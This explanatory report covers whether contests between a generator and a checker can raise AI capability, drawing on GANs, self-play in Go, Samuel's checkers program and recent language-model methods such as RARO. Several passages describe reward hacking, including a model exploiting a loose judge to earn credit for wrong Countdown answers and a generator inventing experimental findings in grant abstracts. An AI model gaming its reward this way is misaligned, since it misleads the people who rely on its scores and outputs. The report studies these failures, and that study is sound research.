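# Whether a contest between a generator and a checker can raise AI capability without a human-written objective

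## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

In machine learning, an adversarial loop is a form of training in which one system gains when another fails and at least one of the two changes in response. Usually one system, the generator, produces something (a move, an image, a proof, the answer to a sum) and the other, the checker, scores it. The checker may be a rule, a program, a trained model or an opponent. Examples include generative adversarial networks (GANs), which researchers have used to generate images; AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself; and Absolute Zero, a language model that sets and solves its own coding problems.

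A contest between a generator and a checker is attractive because nobody has to write down what a good output looks like. Most training needs either many human examples or a hand-written score. Examples only show what people can already do, and scores are hard to write for complicated tasks. A contest produces its own score. It is a separate question whether a rising score means the system has become more capable or only better at that contest, and another whether its behaviour holds up against an opponent trying to break it.

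### A puzzle that is slow to solve and quick to check

In the Game of 24, a player gets four whole numbers between 1 and 13 and must combine them by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing to make 24. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), which used the game to test language models, gives the example 4, 9, 10, 13, with the solution (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Most people need a while to find this solution, but checking it takes only three small calculations and making sure that each number appears exactly once.

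*Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) counts the candidates in the search. Four numbers can be put in 4! orders, and each of the three spaces between them can hold any of four operators, giving 4! × 4³ = 1,536 candidates. Brackets can be placed in five ways, which raises the total to 7,680. A computer can try all of these almost instantly, but six numbers give more than thirty million candidates, while the operations needed to check one increase only from three to five.

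This advantage is called the generation-verification gap, meaning that judging an answer is easier than producing one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any checker becomes a generator if someone feeds it candidates until one passes, so the gap is the work of searching. Whether a clever method can always avoid the search is the P versus NP question, which is still open. In the Game of 24, a candidate that passes is certainly right, but a checker of short stories can only roughly estimate quality. Choosing stories by that estimate raises the average quality without guaranteeing that any chosen story is good.

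For training, the useful version of the gap is a number. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define it for a generator *f* and a checker *g* as

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

where *J*(*f*) is the average score of the generator's raw output and *J*(*f_g*) is the average after the checker has filtered or reweighted that output. (The notation here is slightly simpler than theirs.) Suppose a generator makes a hundred guesses at one puzzle and ten are right. An exact checker keeps those ten, accuracy goes from 10% to 100%, and the gap is 90 points. A sloppy checker that passes nine in ten of the right answers and one in ten of the wrong ones keeps nine of each, so accuracy is 50% and the gap 40 points. A checker that tosses a coin leaves accuracy at 10%, and the gap is zero however many guesses it filters.

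If the generator then trains on what the checker kept, it improves by at least the gap, minus whatever is lost in training. So the gap measures the improvement available from one round of the loop.

Even when a problem is easier to check than to solve, the gap will be large only if the particular checker is good at checking. Song and colleagues tested language models that checked their own answers to 288 small Sudoku puzzles. Sudoku in its general form is a textbook case of a problem that is hard to solve and easy to check. Among the Qwen-2 models, the 7-billion-parameter model solved about 2% of the puzzles and had a gap of roughly zero, because it could not reliably carry out the check. The 72-billion-parameter model solved about 9%, and filtering its answers with its own checks added 17 points.

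On trivia questions, the same experiments found gaps below one point for every Qwen-2 model. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and found that the models could confirm a fact well before they could produce it. The two results are probably compatible, because Davidson and colleagues mostly gave the model a candidate answer, whereas Song and colleagues had each model filter its own guesses. These loops are limited because a checker can only select from what the generator produces, so a model that would recognise the right name but never comes up with it gains nothing from filtering.

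When Song and colleagues had models repeatedly guess answers to school mathematics problems, check their own guesses and retrain, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of different sizes. The models' answers also became less varied.

### Rewards, payoffs and loopholes

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to improve a generator using a checker's scores. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts so that actions with higher reward become more likely. Its policy is the rule it uses to act, which assigns a probability to every available action in each situation. A language model's policy gives the probability of each possible next piece of text.

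In one simple form of the method, a model makes eight guesses at a puzzle and earns 1 for each guess that passes. If two pass, the average score is 0.25. The training step then makes the two passing guesses more likely, in proportion to 0.75, their distance above the average, and the other six less likely, in proportion to 0.25, their distance below it. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and nothing changes. The model therefore learns only from tasks it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so the choice of tasks matters a great deal.

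Reward hacking means earning a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Suppose a programmer writes a checker for the Game of 24 that tests whether the result is 24 and whether only the given numbers appear, but forgets to test that each number is used exactly once. For 4, 9, 10, 13, the answer 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 would earn full marks. Reinforcement learning will tend to find such answers because they are much easier to produce than real solutions.

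In *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (2025), Simonds, Lopez and colleagues trained a model on Countdown, a number puzzle like the Game of 24 but with a varying target. A frozen copy of the model judged the answers, and the team tested four wordings of the judge's instructions. Under the three less explicit wordings, the model in training found wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its true performance fell behind. Under the most explicit wording, it gained about 20%, roughly what it gained with an ordinary program as the checker. Simonds and colleagues take this as evidence that models can supply their own reward without access to the right answers. For Countdown, though, they refined the wording by reducing the number of wrong answers the judge accepted, and counting those requires a checker that already works.

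When the checker is an opponent, this report uses some terms from game theory. A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. In self-play, a system trains against copies or past versions of itself, or plays two roles in turn. If one role invents problems and the other tries to solve them, the roles are called proposer and solver. A player's exploitability is the average amount a best-responding opponent can win against it while its policy stays fixed. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. Someone who plays rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each has an exploitability of 0.1 points a round, because an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%.

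Rock-paper-scissors also shows what can go wrong with self-play. If the first player always plays rock, a successor trained to beat it will play paper, the next will play scissors, and the one after that will play rock. Each player always beats the one before it, but the fourth is the same as the first. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) describes this as a general hazard of games in which A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Such a game may have no best player, in which case it is unclear what training should aim for. Consistently beating earlier versions is therefore weak evidence of strength unless the game is known not to have such cycles.

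### Where people still choose

A loop without a hand-written goal still depends on human choices, which can enter in four places. For each of the eight cases below, the question is which of the four someone had settled in advance.

The designer of a contest decides who counts as the winner. In the Game of 24, for example, a second system, the proposer, could write puzzles for the solver. One designer might reward the proposer for every puzzle the solver fails, and another only for puzzles the solver gets right about half the time. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but the two reward rules will train very different proposers.

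What counts as true is a separate decision. In the Game of 24, arithmetic settles it, so the proposer and solver cannot make a wrong answer correct by agreeing on it. A check with this property is a grounded check. The main examples are the rules of a board game, the running of a program, and a proof assistant (software that tests every step of a formal proof). Someone still has to write the check. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues that checking is easy only once a specification exists, and that writing the specification is itself generation, with the usual difficulty. A language model that applies a standard well may leave things out when writing one, and every later score is then affected by the omission.

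People also choose the tasks. The 1,362 puzzles in the standard Game of 24 collection are sorted by how long human players took to solve them, which gives anyone who trains on them a ready-made scale of difficulty. *RLVE* (2025), a set of training environments for language models, shows how much ingenuity choosing tasks can take. One environment takes a completed Sudoku grid and blanks out cells. Another picks a function, differentiates it, and asks the model to integrate the result. Neither environment needs a solver, because a person noticed that the problem could be built backwards from its answer.

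The last place is what the starting model already knows. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two language models of similar size identical reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started at a similarly low level, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B reached 30%. Before the training, Qwen already tended to check its intermediate results and back out of approaches that failed, and Llama mostly did not. When the researchers first showed Llama worked examples of those habits, it caught up with Qwen. This happened even when every example ended in a wrong answer, which is fairly strong evidence that the improvement came from the habits rather than from correct solutions. Placeholder text of the same length did not help. The reward rule was the same throughout, so much of the difference in outcome came from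 the base model, which is the pretrained language model from which the loop starts, with everything it has absorbed from human writing.

Schaul (2024) makes the optimistic case in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*. He argues that an agent in a closed system can master any capability it is meant to have if its feedback is informative and aligned with what one wants, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity. This is a position paper, so the claim rests on argument. Most of the difficulty is in meeting the conditions. Aligned feedback requires someone to have decided correctly who wins and what is true, and broad experience depends on the tasks and the starting model.

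### Checkers, curiosity and the noisy screen

The idea dates back to at least 1959, when Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* reported a program that learned to play better than its author in eight or ten hours of machine time. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as control of the centre. To learn the weights, it played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept its weights fixed throughout each game. A neutral part of the program judged which player had won or was ahead, and if it was Alpha, Beta took over Alpha's weights. After Alpha received three black marks for failing to win, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero to get its learning unstuck.

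Samuel made many decisions before the program began learning. He wrote all 38 features by hand because he could find no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own. He also fixed another term, which favored having more pieces than the opponent. He observed that reversing the sign of that term would make the program play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving pieces away. He counted the sign among the instructions that define the task.

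A footnote gives another reason for fixing the term. Alpha learned by making its score for the present position agree with the score it got by looking ahead. A program that could choose any features could do this by counting the squares on the board. That count never changes, so the two scores would always agree, but the program would learn nothing about checkers.

Bad play by the opponent also often misled Samuel's program, because a position that turns out well after a blunder looks better than it was. Samuel dealt with this by making the program adjust less when a position turned out better than predicted than when it turned out worse.

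Around 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the contest outside board games. His scheme, artificial curiosity, has a controller network that acts on the world and a predictor network that forecasts how the world will respond. The predictor learns to reduce its errors, and the controller is rewarded for those same errors. Schmidhuber's later survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019), describes the predictor's loss as the controller's gain and presents GANs as instances of the scheme. Nobody tells the controller what to look for. It should go wherever the predictor still makes errors, stay until the predictor has learned, and then move on because no reward is left there.

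Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, explained why this breaks down when the world contains chance. Suppose the controller can watch either a lamp that always lights or a fair coin being tossed, and the predictor starts by giving each outcome a probability of one half. The predictor's squared error, which is the controller's reward, is then 0.25 for either. If the error on the lamp halves with every visit, the total reward from the lamp can never exceed 0.5, however often the controller returns. One half is already the best possible forecast for the coin, so the error there stays at 0.25, and three visits give a total reward of 0.75. A controller that maximises reward will end up watching the coin for ever, or, in the example Schmidhuber uses in his survey, a television screen full of white noise. It keeps winning the contest even though the predictor has stopped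 learning.

His remedy was to reward the controller for the predictor's improvement. In the toy example, the lamp now gives a total reward of 0.25, the full amount its error can fall, and the coin gives none. In a small simulated world of 100 states, partly random and partly predictable, a controller using this kind of reward reduced the predictor's error on the predictable part up to ten times faster than random exploration did. The experiment did not compare this controller with the 1990 scheme, so the case against rewarding raw error rests on the argument, which is hard to fault.

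Anything the predictor is too limited to learn has the same effect as random noise. In the Game of 24, for example, the puzzle 1, 1, 1, 1 is unsolvable because no arrangement makes more than 4. A proposer that earns a point for every failure can keep writing that puzzle, and a solver that gets all eight of its guesses wrong has nothing to learn from. Samuel's program risked the opposite problem, a score that was always right because it measured nothing. In both cases, the quantity being optimized reaches its best value while ability does not improve.

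### Two tests

Because winning and learning can part in this way, the reward inside a loop cannot be the evidence that the loop works.

One test is whether ability rose on tasks outside the game. Simonds and colleagues ran a minimal version, using puzzles of the same kind as in training. An ordinary program could recompute the true Countdown score, so they could see that their judges with loosely worded instructions had failed. A stronger version uses problems of another kind, from a source that played no part in the training loop. Samuel did something similar when he compared his checkers program's preferences with masters' moves in published games.

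The other test is whether the ability holds against a fresh adversary, an attacker trained against the finished system that the system did not face in training. A win for the attacker shows a real weakness, but if it loses, a better attacker might still succeed, so the test gives only a lower bound on exploitability. Where the loop has a checker and no opponent, the attacker looks for wrong answers that the checker will pass. Good results against ordinary opponents do not show that a system would pass this test. Some fairly good amateurs who played Samuel's program partway through its first 28 games called it "tricky but beatable", and they had not practised against it.

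## Generators trained to pass for human data

A contest can do without a written objective if it has a collection of examples to imitate. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator turns random numbers into images. The checker, which GAN papers call the discriminator, looks at one image at a time and estimates the probability that it came from a set of real images. The checker trains to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator trains to make it fail. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and proved that, if both players are as capable as they could be, the contest ends with a generator that reproduces the distribution of the data exactly.

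### Why the contest ends in a copy

Let $D(x)$ be the checker's estimate that image $x$ is real, and let $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ be the distributions of real and generated images. The whole contest is over one number:

$$V(D,G)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{gen}}}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

The first term is high when the checker gives real images a high probability, and the second is high when it gives generated images a low probability. The checker adjusts $D$ to raise $V$, and the generator adjusts its output to lower $V$.

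Suppose the generator stands still. Image $x$ then contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to the total. This is largest where $p_{\text{data}}(x)/D(x)=p_{\text{gen}}(x)/(1-D(x))$, and solving for $D(x)$ gives the best possible checker:

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{gen}}(x)}$$

If real and generated images arrive in equal numbers, $D^*(x)$ is simply the share of the appearances of $x$ that are real.

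To see what the generator faces, put $D^*$ back into $V$. Let $m$ be the average of the two distributions, so that $D^*=p_{\text{data}}/2m$ and $1-D^*=p_{\text{gen}}/2m$. The 2 in each denominator contributes $-\log 2$, and the rest measures how far each distribution lies from the average:

$$V(D^*,G)=-\log 4+2\,\text{JSD}(p_{\text{data}},p_{\text{gen}})$$

$$\text{JSD}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}}{m}\right]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{gen}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{gen}}}{m}\right]$$

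JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The generator's lowest possible loss against the best checker is therefore $-\log 4$, which it reaches only when its distribution matches the data distribution.

A world with two possible pictures makes this concrete. Say 80% of the real pictures show a cat and 20% a dog, while the generator produces half of each. The best checker gives a cat picture a probability of 0.8/1.3 ≈ 0.615 of being real and a dog picture 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.286. The value is

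$$0.8\log 0.615+0.2\log 0.286+0.5\log 0.385+0.5\log 0.714\approx-1.285$$

Pictures of cats pass as real more easily than pictures of dogs, so the generator produces more cats. When cats make up 80% of its output, the checker's best estimate of the probability that a picture is real is 0.5 for both cats and dogs. The value is then $-\log 4\approx-1.386$, and the generator cannot improve its result any further.

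Whoever assembles the training pictures decides what counts as right for the generator, without stating it explicitly. If the set has four cats for every dog and includes some blurry photographs, the generator has to match both. At equilibrium the generator imitates the data, so one that drew only excellent cats would do worse than one that matched the mixture.

The proof assumes a checker of unlimited capacity that reaches its best response at every step. Goodfellow's later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) adds that the game converges if training can set both players' outputs directly, one input at a time. In practice, training adjusts the weights of two finite networks using a finite set of pictures. Goodfellow and colleagues alternated one checker step with one generator step. They also had to change the generator's objective for the early stages, when the checker rejects poor images so confidently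 that the original formula barely shows the generator how to improve. They claimed only that the resulting digits and faces were competitive with those from the better methods of the time.

### Collapse, cycling and a checker that is too small

The two-picture world also shows how training can go wrong. If the checker is frozen at 0.615 for cats and 0.286 for dogs, the generator's best reply is to draw only cats, because cats pass more easily. This is mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a small part of the data's variety. Every dog picture is now a real photograph, so when the checker catches up, $D^*$ is 1 for dogs and 0.8/1.8 ≈ 0.444 for cats. The generator's best reply is then to draw only dogs. The checker adapts again, and the generator goes back to cats, much like the rock-paper-scissors players who each beat only their predecessor.

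Smaller steps make the swings milder but don't rule them out. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a generator that trains too long between checker updates would collapse, which they called "the Helvetica scenario". Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained the generator against the checker as it would be after further updates. In the toy world, a generator trained this way would not adopt an all-cat policy, because its training would account for the checker's reply. Metz and colleagues report that the method fixes mode collapse and increases variety.

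Foresight does not help if the checker is too small to detect missing variety. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* that a checker with $p$ parameters cannot reliably tell the full data distribution from one containing only about $p/\varepsilon^2$ distinct images, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the advantage the checker is allowed. A network of that size can carry out only a limited range of tests, and a large enough random sample gives nearly the same average as the whole distribution on all of them. A generator that memorised and replayed the sample would therefore pass any checker of that size. Giving the checker more real images does not help, because the limit comes from its size.

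Arora and colleagues also showed that, for any data, a mixture of moderately many generators can reduce a checker of fixed size to guessing. A checker that can only guess is therefore poor evidence that the generator has learned the data. With only one generator and one checker, the contest may have no stable end point.

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox to test whether a generator's output lacks variety. Among 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even with 365 possible days, because duplicates become likely once a sample reaches roughly the square root of the number of possibilities. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) reports that, in their test on generated faces, a batch of about 400 contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests the generator could produce around 160,000 distinct faces, fewer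 than the 200,000-plus photographs in its training set. The calculation assumes that all faces are about equally common, and if a few turn up very often, the true total could be larger. Arora and Zhang argue that the test also works for uneven distributions, and a generator that keeps repeating a few faces would still lack variety.

The numbers above are for image generators from 2014 to 2017. Researchers have since applied the contest between generator and checker to language models, where collapse and cycling also occur.

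### RARO, a contest over expert answers

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied the idea to behaviour instead of pictures, training a policy to act so that a checker cannot distinguish its actions from an expert's. The method requires only recordings of the expert, not a reward from the environment, and it outperformed earlier methods of its kind at imitating complex behaviour in large simulated environments.

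*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025; ICML 2026) applies this approach to reasoning. Its method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), starts from questions paired with an expert's final answers, without the reasoning behind them. Ordinary fine-tuning on such pairs teaches a model to answer immediately. Teaching it to reason first would ideally mean raising the probability of the expert's answer summed over every line of reasoning that could lead to it, but there are far too many to sum.

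RARO gets round the sum by learning a reward $r(a,q)$ for answer $a$ to question $q$. Suppose the generator maximises this reward but pays a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from its starting point. The reward that makes the expert's answers most likely under such a generator can then be reached by moving in the direction

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\nabla r(a,q)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{generator}}[\nabla r(a,q)]\Big)$$

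Training raises the reward for what the expert wrote and lowers it for what the generator wrote. A discriminator is trained to make the same distinction, so the adversarial contest follows from the ordinary aim of making the expert's answers probable.

In the simplest version, the checker, or critic, sees one answer and classifies it as the expert's or the generator's. Near the GAN equilibrium, the critic can only guess, so the rewards become random. RARO's critic therefore sees both answers to the same question and picks the expert's or declares a tie. For Countdown, Cai and colleagues gave the critic 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a wrong pick, so picking has a higher expected reward than a tie only when the pick is more than 55% likely to be right. The generator received 1 when the critic mistook its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.

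One language model plays both the generator and the critic with the same weights, and a single training step improves both. Half of the critic's exercises come from the current round and half from a replay buffer, which stores every answer the generator has given so far.

Cai and colleagues compared RARO with several methods that use the same expert answers, and with reinforcement learning with a true verifier, a program that determines whether an answer is right. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters for Countdown and 7 billion for the other two rows.

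| Task | Before training | Fine-tuning on answers | Best rival without a verifier | RARO | True verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (accuracy) | 2.0% | 40.7% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath (accuracy) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry (wins against the expert's poem) | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 25.0% | none exists |

RARO beats the best rival by 13.7 points on Countdown, 8.2 on DeepMath and 19.1 on poetry. In this version of Countdown, the task is to make 24 from four numbers up to 50, and RARO comes within about three points of the true verifier. On DeepMath, a collection of general mathematics problems, it is almost nine points behind the verifier.

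The difference between the two probably comes from how hard the answers are to check. In a Countdown example from Cai and colleagues, the critic works out both expressions and picks the one that equals 24. In a DeepMath example, it solves the integral itself and looks for the answer that matches its own. A critic that has to solve a problem to judge it will be little help on problems the generator cannot solve, particularly when both are the same model.

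The method still depends on many human choices. In both mathematical tasks, the critic's prompt tells it to determine which answer is correct. That instruction is a human-written objective, even though the reward depends only on identifying the expert's answer. The base model could already do enough arithmetic to follow the instruction. The poetry result depends on a different standard, because GPT-5 wrote the prompts from existing poems and then judged the results. The 25% win rate means that GPT-5 chose the generated poem a quarter of the time, and a panel of readers might choose differently.

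Training with RARO is also slower than training with a verifier. Each step takes 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath, and RARO needs more steps because the critic has to become useful before the generator can learn much from it.

### What happens when parts of RARO are missing

Cai and colleagues removed the method's parts one at a time and retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath to see which parts mattered. The full method scored 41.3%, and plain fine-tuning of the same model scored 35.7%.

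| Part removed | DeepMath accuracy |
|---|---|
| Replay buffer | 35.4% |
| Critic's reasoning before its verdict | 35.9% |
| Comparison with the expert's answer | 36.9% |
| Tie option | 38.6% |
| Shared weights | 39.4% |

Cai and colleagues call every one of these drops significant, but each score has an uncertainty of about 1.9 points, so the differences for the tie option and the shared weights could be due to chance. The evidence for the replay buffer is much stronger, because the training curves show the failure that occurs without it. With no old answers to train on, the critic lost the ability to recognise them, and the generator cycled through a fixed set of deceptive strategies, returning to each one once the critic could no longer detect it. After about 300 steps the critic's reward began to fluctuate sharply, and eventually it labelled everything a tie.

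The critic that had to give its verdict without reasoning also ended up declaring ties. The tie reward encourages this, because a critic with no skill earns 0.55 by always declaring a tie but averages only 0.5 by guessing. If every verdict is a tie, every answer earns the same 0.6, so learning stops even though both players still earn reasonable rewards. In the full method, the critic also declared ties about 70% of the time, but its other verdicts carried enough information for the generator to improve.

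Even the full method was unsteady on poetry. Both players' rewards and the score on held-out prompts oscillated during training, although the trend was upward.

### A larger checker, trained separately

Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, returned to a checker that is given one answer at a time, a setup that Cai and colleagues had found unstable. Their checker is a separate model that can be much larger than the generator. The generator's reward is the probability the checker assigns to its answer being a reference answer, whereas the simple version of RARO used a yes-or-no verdict. They also skipped the checker's updates when its accuracy rose too high, so that the generator still had some chance of passing.

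With a large enough checker, this method matched a true verifier. On multiplying four-digit numbers, the generator scored 94.9% with a 4-billion-parameter checker and 93.8% with the verifier. On a version of Countdown in which the model edits a small program, it scored 87.8% with a 32-billion-parameter checker and 85.8% with the verifier, but only 71.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter checker. The leads over the verifier are within the margin of error, and Bou and colleagues trained their own method for more steps than the comparison runs. Even so, the size of the checker clearly mattered, as one would expect from the theory of GANs.

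On the third task, converting a text description of a molecule into its chemical formula, the learned checker did beat the verifier, by 81.6% to 67.9%. The learned checker gave higher scores to formulas that were nearly right, so the generator could learn even from a group of guesses that were all wrong. But plain fine-tuning reached 94.5%, so the contest was unnecessary on this task. On multiplication, fine-tuning scored only 0.5%. Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning matters less for the formulas, which would explain why copying the answers was enough.

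A common worry is that such checkers learn to recognise style. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) raises this objection to any checker whose training labels all expert reasoning good and all generated reasoning bad. Its remedy is to label generated reasoning good when it reaches the expert's answer, and to label expert reasoning bad when errors have been deliberately inserted into it. Numbers and formulas leave little room for style, so they are an easier test for Bou and colleagues than prose would be.

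In an experiment with prose, a generator was trained to write abstracts of research papers, with only biomedical abstracts as references and without being told the subject. In one run the checker was a frozen copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, which was told the subject in its prompt and shown a real abstract next to each generated one. The generator's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. When the checker trained alongside the generator, the output moved to biomedicine, and its variety dipped and then recovered. Mode collapse is evidently still easy to produce in 2026, and a checker that keeps learning gives some protection against it.

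### Whether imitation sets a ceiling

The GAN derivation supports, in one precise sense, the common claim that imitation cannot take a system beyond the people it imitates. If the cats in the two-picture world are right answers and the dogs are wrong ones, the experts are right 80% of the time. A generator that is always right is easy to catch, because every wrong answer must be an expert's. The best checker gives wrong answers a probability of 1 of coming from an expert and right answers a probability of 0.444, so the generator can raise its reward by making mistakes. It is at equilibrium when it is wrong as often as the experts.

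An optimal pairwise critic would apply the same logic, since whenever the two answers differ, the wrong one must be the expert's. In practice, a critic prompted to pick the correct answer might keep preferring correct answers for a while, which would help the generator, but training tends to weaken that preference.

None of the RARO experiments showed a generator surpassing its experts. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown answers, and Cai and colleagues discarded every puzzle it failed to solve, so the experts scored 100% by construction. The DeepMath references are the known correct answers. Poetry was the only task where a generator could have surpassed the experts, but it won a quarter of its comparisons, and half would have meant equality.

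The experiments do refute a different version of the claim, that an imitator learns only what its examples show. The Countdown examples contain finished expressions and no working, yet the model trained with RARO searches for its answers. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, it tries one combination after another, labels each one too high or too low, and finds 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) on its twentieth attempt. The fine-tuned model's accuracy stays at 40.7% however much text it is allowed to write. RARO's accuracy rises from 33.1% with 256 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning to 61.3% with 4,096, twice the length used in training.

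The expert answers rewarded searching but could not have taught the model to search. RARO most likely strengthened the habits of checking and backtracking that Gandhi and colleagues had found in a Qwen-2.5 base model. It is an open question whether RARO would work as well on a model without those habits, such as the Llama model they studied.

The trained critic can also be used to select answers. Cai and colleagues had the trained generator produce several answers and the critic choose one by knockout tournament, which raised accuracy on Countdown from 54.4% to 75.0%. On DeepMath, selecting from sixteen candidates raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from about 58% to 68.4%. If the critic has learned to recognise good answers and not merely the expert's habits, this kind of selection could in principle let a system outperform the experts whose demonstrations it was trained on.

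A generator could surpass the experts it imitates in two other ways. A data set can combine many experts, each answering the questions they know best, and a generator that matched all of them would be better than any one of them. A search procedure learned from easy puzzles may also solve some puzzles that the expert could not. The Countdown puzzles that GPT-5 failed would have been a natural test of this, but Cai and colleagues discarded them.

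Training a generator to pass for human data does not reward a true statement over a false one that looks the same. Bou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter generator to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, given only a title. Evaluators who had or were working towards biomedical doctorates saw a real and a generated abstract, and mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time, give or take nine points, compared with 44% before the training. Five language models that had played no part in the training were fooled less often, 35% of the time, but no other generator fooled them more than 4% of the time. The later abstracts are more coherently argued and support their hypotheses with preliminary findings, which the generator had to invent because it had only a title. Real abstracts report such findings, so the contest rewards reporting them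 whether or not anyone did the experiment.

Bou and colleagues propose giving both the generator and the checker real results to work from. For tasks that can be partly checked exactly, *Right in the Right Way* (2026) instead multiplies the imitation score by the score of a true verifier. An answer that fails the verifier then scores zero, however expert it looks, and the examples shape only the qualities that the verifier does not measure.

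## Self-play in Go and hide-and-seek

A generator trained by imitation needs examples to copy, but a program can learn a board game without them because the rules determine who won. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started with random moves and played only against itself. It became far stronger than the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

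### How AlphaGo Zero learns

A neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for every possible move, along with a value between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win. The weights start out random, so neither output is useful at first.

Before each move, the program uses the network in a tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network estimates the value of that position, and the search adds the estimate to the running average of every move along the line. At each step, the search follows the move $a$ with the highest

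$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the average value found after $a$ so far, $P(a)$ is the network's probability for $a$, $N(a)$ is the number of visits to $a$, and $c$ is a constant. The search tries the network's favourites early, but the second term shrinks with each visit, so a move with poor results soon loses out.

Suppose there are two legal moves, A and B, to which the network assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Every position the search finds after A has a value of −0.2, and every position after B has a value of 0.4. With $c=1$, the search visits A 12 times and B 88 times in a hundred simulations, which corrects the network's initial preference for A, the worse move.

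The program then picks its move according to the visit counts and continues until the game ends. The rules give a result $z$, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\log P(a)$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value estimate $v$ towards the actual result. The second pulls the move probabilities towards the search's shares of visits, $\pi$, which are 0.12 and 0.88 in the example. A better network makes the next search stronger, and a stronger search produces better games to learn from.

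The search acts as a checker on the network's proposals, and its advantage over the network alone was still large at the end of training. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 on the Elo scale with search and 3,055 without it, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. In Song and colleagues' self-checking language models, the checker's advantage almost vanished within three rounds. It probably lasts longer in Go because the rules determine the result of every finished game, and that result corrects the values the search relies on.

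### Three days and forty days

The first training run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0 in a match. The older program had trained for several months.

DeepMind then started again from random weights with a network twice as deep, training it for 40 days on 29 million games. According to Discover Magazine, the new network passed AlphaGo Master after 21 days. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and hand-made features, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. By the end of the run, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than every earlier version and beat Master 89–11.

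AlphaGo Zero's first run provides the cleanest comparison between self-play and imitation. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did and played better at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours and finished stronger.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later dropped some for variations that were new to professionals. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things human players learn.

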